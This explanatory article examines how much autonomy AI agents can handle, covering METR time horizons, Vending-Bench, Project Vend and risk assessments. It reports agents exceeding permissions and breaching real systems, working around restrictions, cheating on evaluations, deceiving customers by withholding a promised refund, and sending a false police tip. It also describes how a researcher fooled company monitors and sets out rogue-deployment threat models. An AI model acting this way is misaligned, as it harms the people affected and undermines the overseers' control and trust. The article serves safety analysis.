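Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually learning to trust the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is reasonable evidence that people gave models less autonomy in programming than the models could handle. It doesn't show how much less, because staff still intervened about three times per session.

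Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving actions in advance and more on watching for trouble. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About a quarter of its stops were to clarify a vague request or to ask for missing passwords or access, which METR's tasks supply from the start. When people interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. OpenAI similarly found that people had helped with over half of its agents' successful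 four-to-eight-hour tasks, though neither company reports how many of those tasks would have failed without help.

A developer can also give its AI agents less freedom even as they become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that runs training environments and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. The agents were no less capable afterwards, but they had to work under much tighter restrictions.

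### What happens when an agent runs a business?

Running a small shop requires most of the abilities that METR's tasks leave out, though no single step is difficult. In 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation of such a business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for its vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the money. A run takes more than 20 million tokens, so the agent must manage the business consistently for far longer than any one decision requires.

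The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and then rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

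Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent found unusual products and suppliers, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist. For a time it also claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blazer to deliver orders.

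In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models and better tools for tracking costs and customers, and it largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. The agent was still easy to persuade. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until somebody pointed out that American law forbids trading onion futures.

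By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could turn $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in a revised version of Vending-Bench. The agent was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, and Andon Labs found that it had promised a customer a refund and then deliberately not paid it. An owner who checked only the accounts would not have noticed a problem. Opus 4.6 didn't lose track of the business as early agents had, but it still needed supervision because of how it made its money.

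These experiments cover a handful of shops, and the newest models may do much better. They still show that a horizon measured on software is a poor guide to how well an agent can run a simple business. METR observed in November 2025 that agents able to solve many hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's progress report for March to June 2026 described a similar gap in more capable agents. They finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did much worse at strategic judgement and at predicting what an opponent would do.

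### How reliable does an unsupervised agent have to be?

The answer depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a success is worth V, a failure costs L, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If nobody checks the work, using the agent pays only if p × V is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means:

p > L / (V + L)

If fixing the double charge saves the shop $400 of an engineer's time and a bad repair costs another $400 to undo, an agent that succeeds half the time breaks even. To break even, the agent has to succeed 90% of the time if a bad repair costs $3,600, and 99% of the time if it costs about $40,000. A rough extrapolation of METR's curve suggests that Opus 4.6 succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 20 seconds.

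Checking the work can raise the success rate. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of fixing the bug on each attempt, and the shop has automatic tests that catch nine out of ten bad repairs and never reject a good one. Whenever the tests reject a repair, the agent starts again, up to five attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, the shop ends up with a good repair 89% of the time.

Real attempts at the same bug aren't independent. The last row of the table is based on a pattern like GPT-5's near its time horizon, where the agent always fixes a third of such bugs, never fixes another third, and has a 50% chance per attempt of fixing each of the rest.

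| Procedure | Good repair accepted | Bad repair accepted | No repair accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Up to five independent attempts | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| Up to five attempts, failures tend to repeat | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Retrying produces more good repairs, but it also gives bad ones more chances to pass the tests. On a bug the agent can't fix, it keeps submitting bad repairs until one passes or it runs out of attempts. If a good repair is worth $400, and ignoring the small cost of running the agent, a single attempt pays as long as a bad repair that passes costs less than $4,000. If the agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same bugs, allowing five attempts pays only if that cost is below about $1,500.

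Better tests help much more than further retries. If the tests caught 99% of bad repairs, the share of bad repairs in the last row would fall from 17% to 2%, and five attempts would be worthwhile up to a cost of about $13,000. The agent's time horizon would be the same. This is one reason companies can get so much use out of agents in programming, where tests are cheap, but still have to supervise them elsewhere.

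If an action can't be undone, all of this works only when the check comes first. The shop can test a repair on a copy of its website, but it can't take back an email telling 10,000 customers they will get a refund. Anthropic examined a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Around 73% of all the actions in the sample appeared to have some human involvement, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is lower.

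Even if each action had only a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In reality, such actions are probably concentrated in particular jobs, which makes it easier to require approval for them without slowing down everything else.

### Time horizons as warning thresholds

Evaluators have used time horizons to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. In August 2025, METR judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It set out the argument in more detail that November, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two dangers METR considered were that AI might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold and that it might replicate on its own, which would mean getting the money and computers it needs to keep running and preventing anyone from shutting it down.

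The new model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR estimated how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, assumed that the company might have had equally capable models 60 days earlier, and took a result near the top of the plausible range. This gave a worst case of about 13.5 hours by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too short for either danger.

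The main reason was reliability. METR expected agents with a 50% horizon of 20 hours to fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, so people would still have to review their work. If reviewing code takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand, researchers can't become ten times faster, even if agents write the code instantly. An agent trying to survive on its own would also have to evade the police and fraud investigators, which is much harder than working undisturbed in a test environment. METR had generally seen agents do worse in the real world than on benchmarks, so it treated the horizon as a rough upper limit on what they could do.

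METR was confident that a 20-hour horizon was safe, but it did not treat 20 hours as the point at which it expected disaster. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 is therefore not evidence that the model can replicate on its own, but the argument no longer rules this out.

By then the measurement had already become a problem. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder noted. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

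| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | |

METR considered none of these measurements robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. The cheating may be more useful than any of the three horizons for deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised.

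METR assesses whole companies as well as single models. METR (2025) announced periodic company assessments in November 2025, and the first came out in May 2026, before the GPT-5.6 Sol test. METR has continued to test single models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The first company assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR considered what the agents can do, whether they might try to start one, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it very hard to shut down.

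The time horizon helps answer only the first of those three questions. On the second, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to. METR knew of no serious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. On the third, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

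This approach more directly addresses whether an agent can safely be left alone, but it depends on the companies' cooperation. They could redact information, and METR let each of them withdraw without public notice. The approach also produces a judgement rather than a number like the time horizon. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now asks developers for evidence on misaligned behaviour, whether agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is accelerating research.

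### Serious actions can be short

A horizon threshold is meant to catch agents that could carry out long, difficult plans, so it doesn't cover an agent that does something harmful in a few minutes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal.

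In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. A person could fill in such a form in minutes. The model could do it without a long-term plan because it had access to the live website and nobody was watching closely enough to stop it.

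Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), several models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. These models were among Anthropic's most capable, so their skill did matter here. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody at the company knew about them for about three months, until a review that began on 23 July found them.

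A longer horizon may make such incidents more likely if it comes partly from persistence. One user in tdko's thread thought the main difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was an "utter refusal to give up". Persistence is useful when an agent's program won't run, but dangerous when the agent reaches a restriction its owner set deliberately. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, regardless of the model's time horizon.
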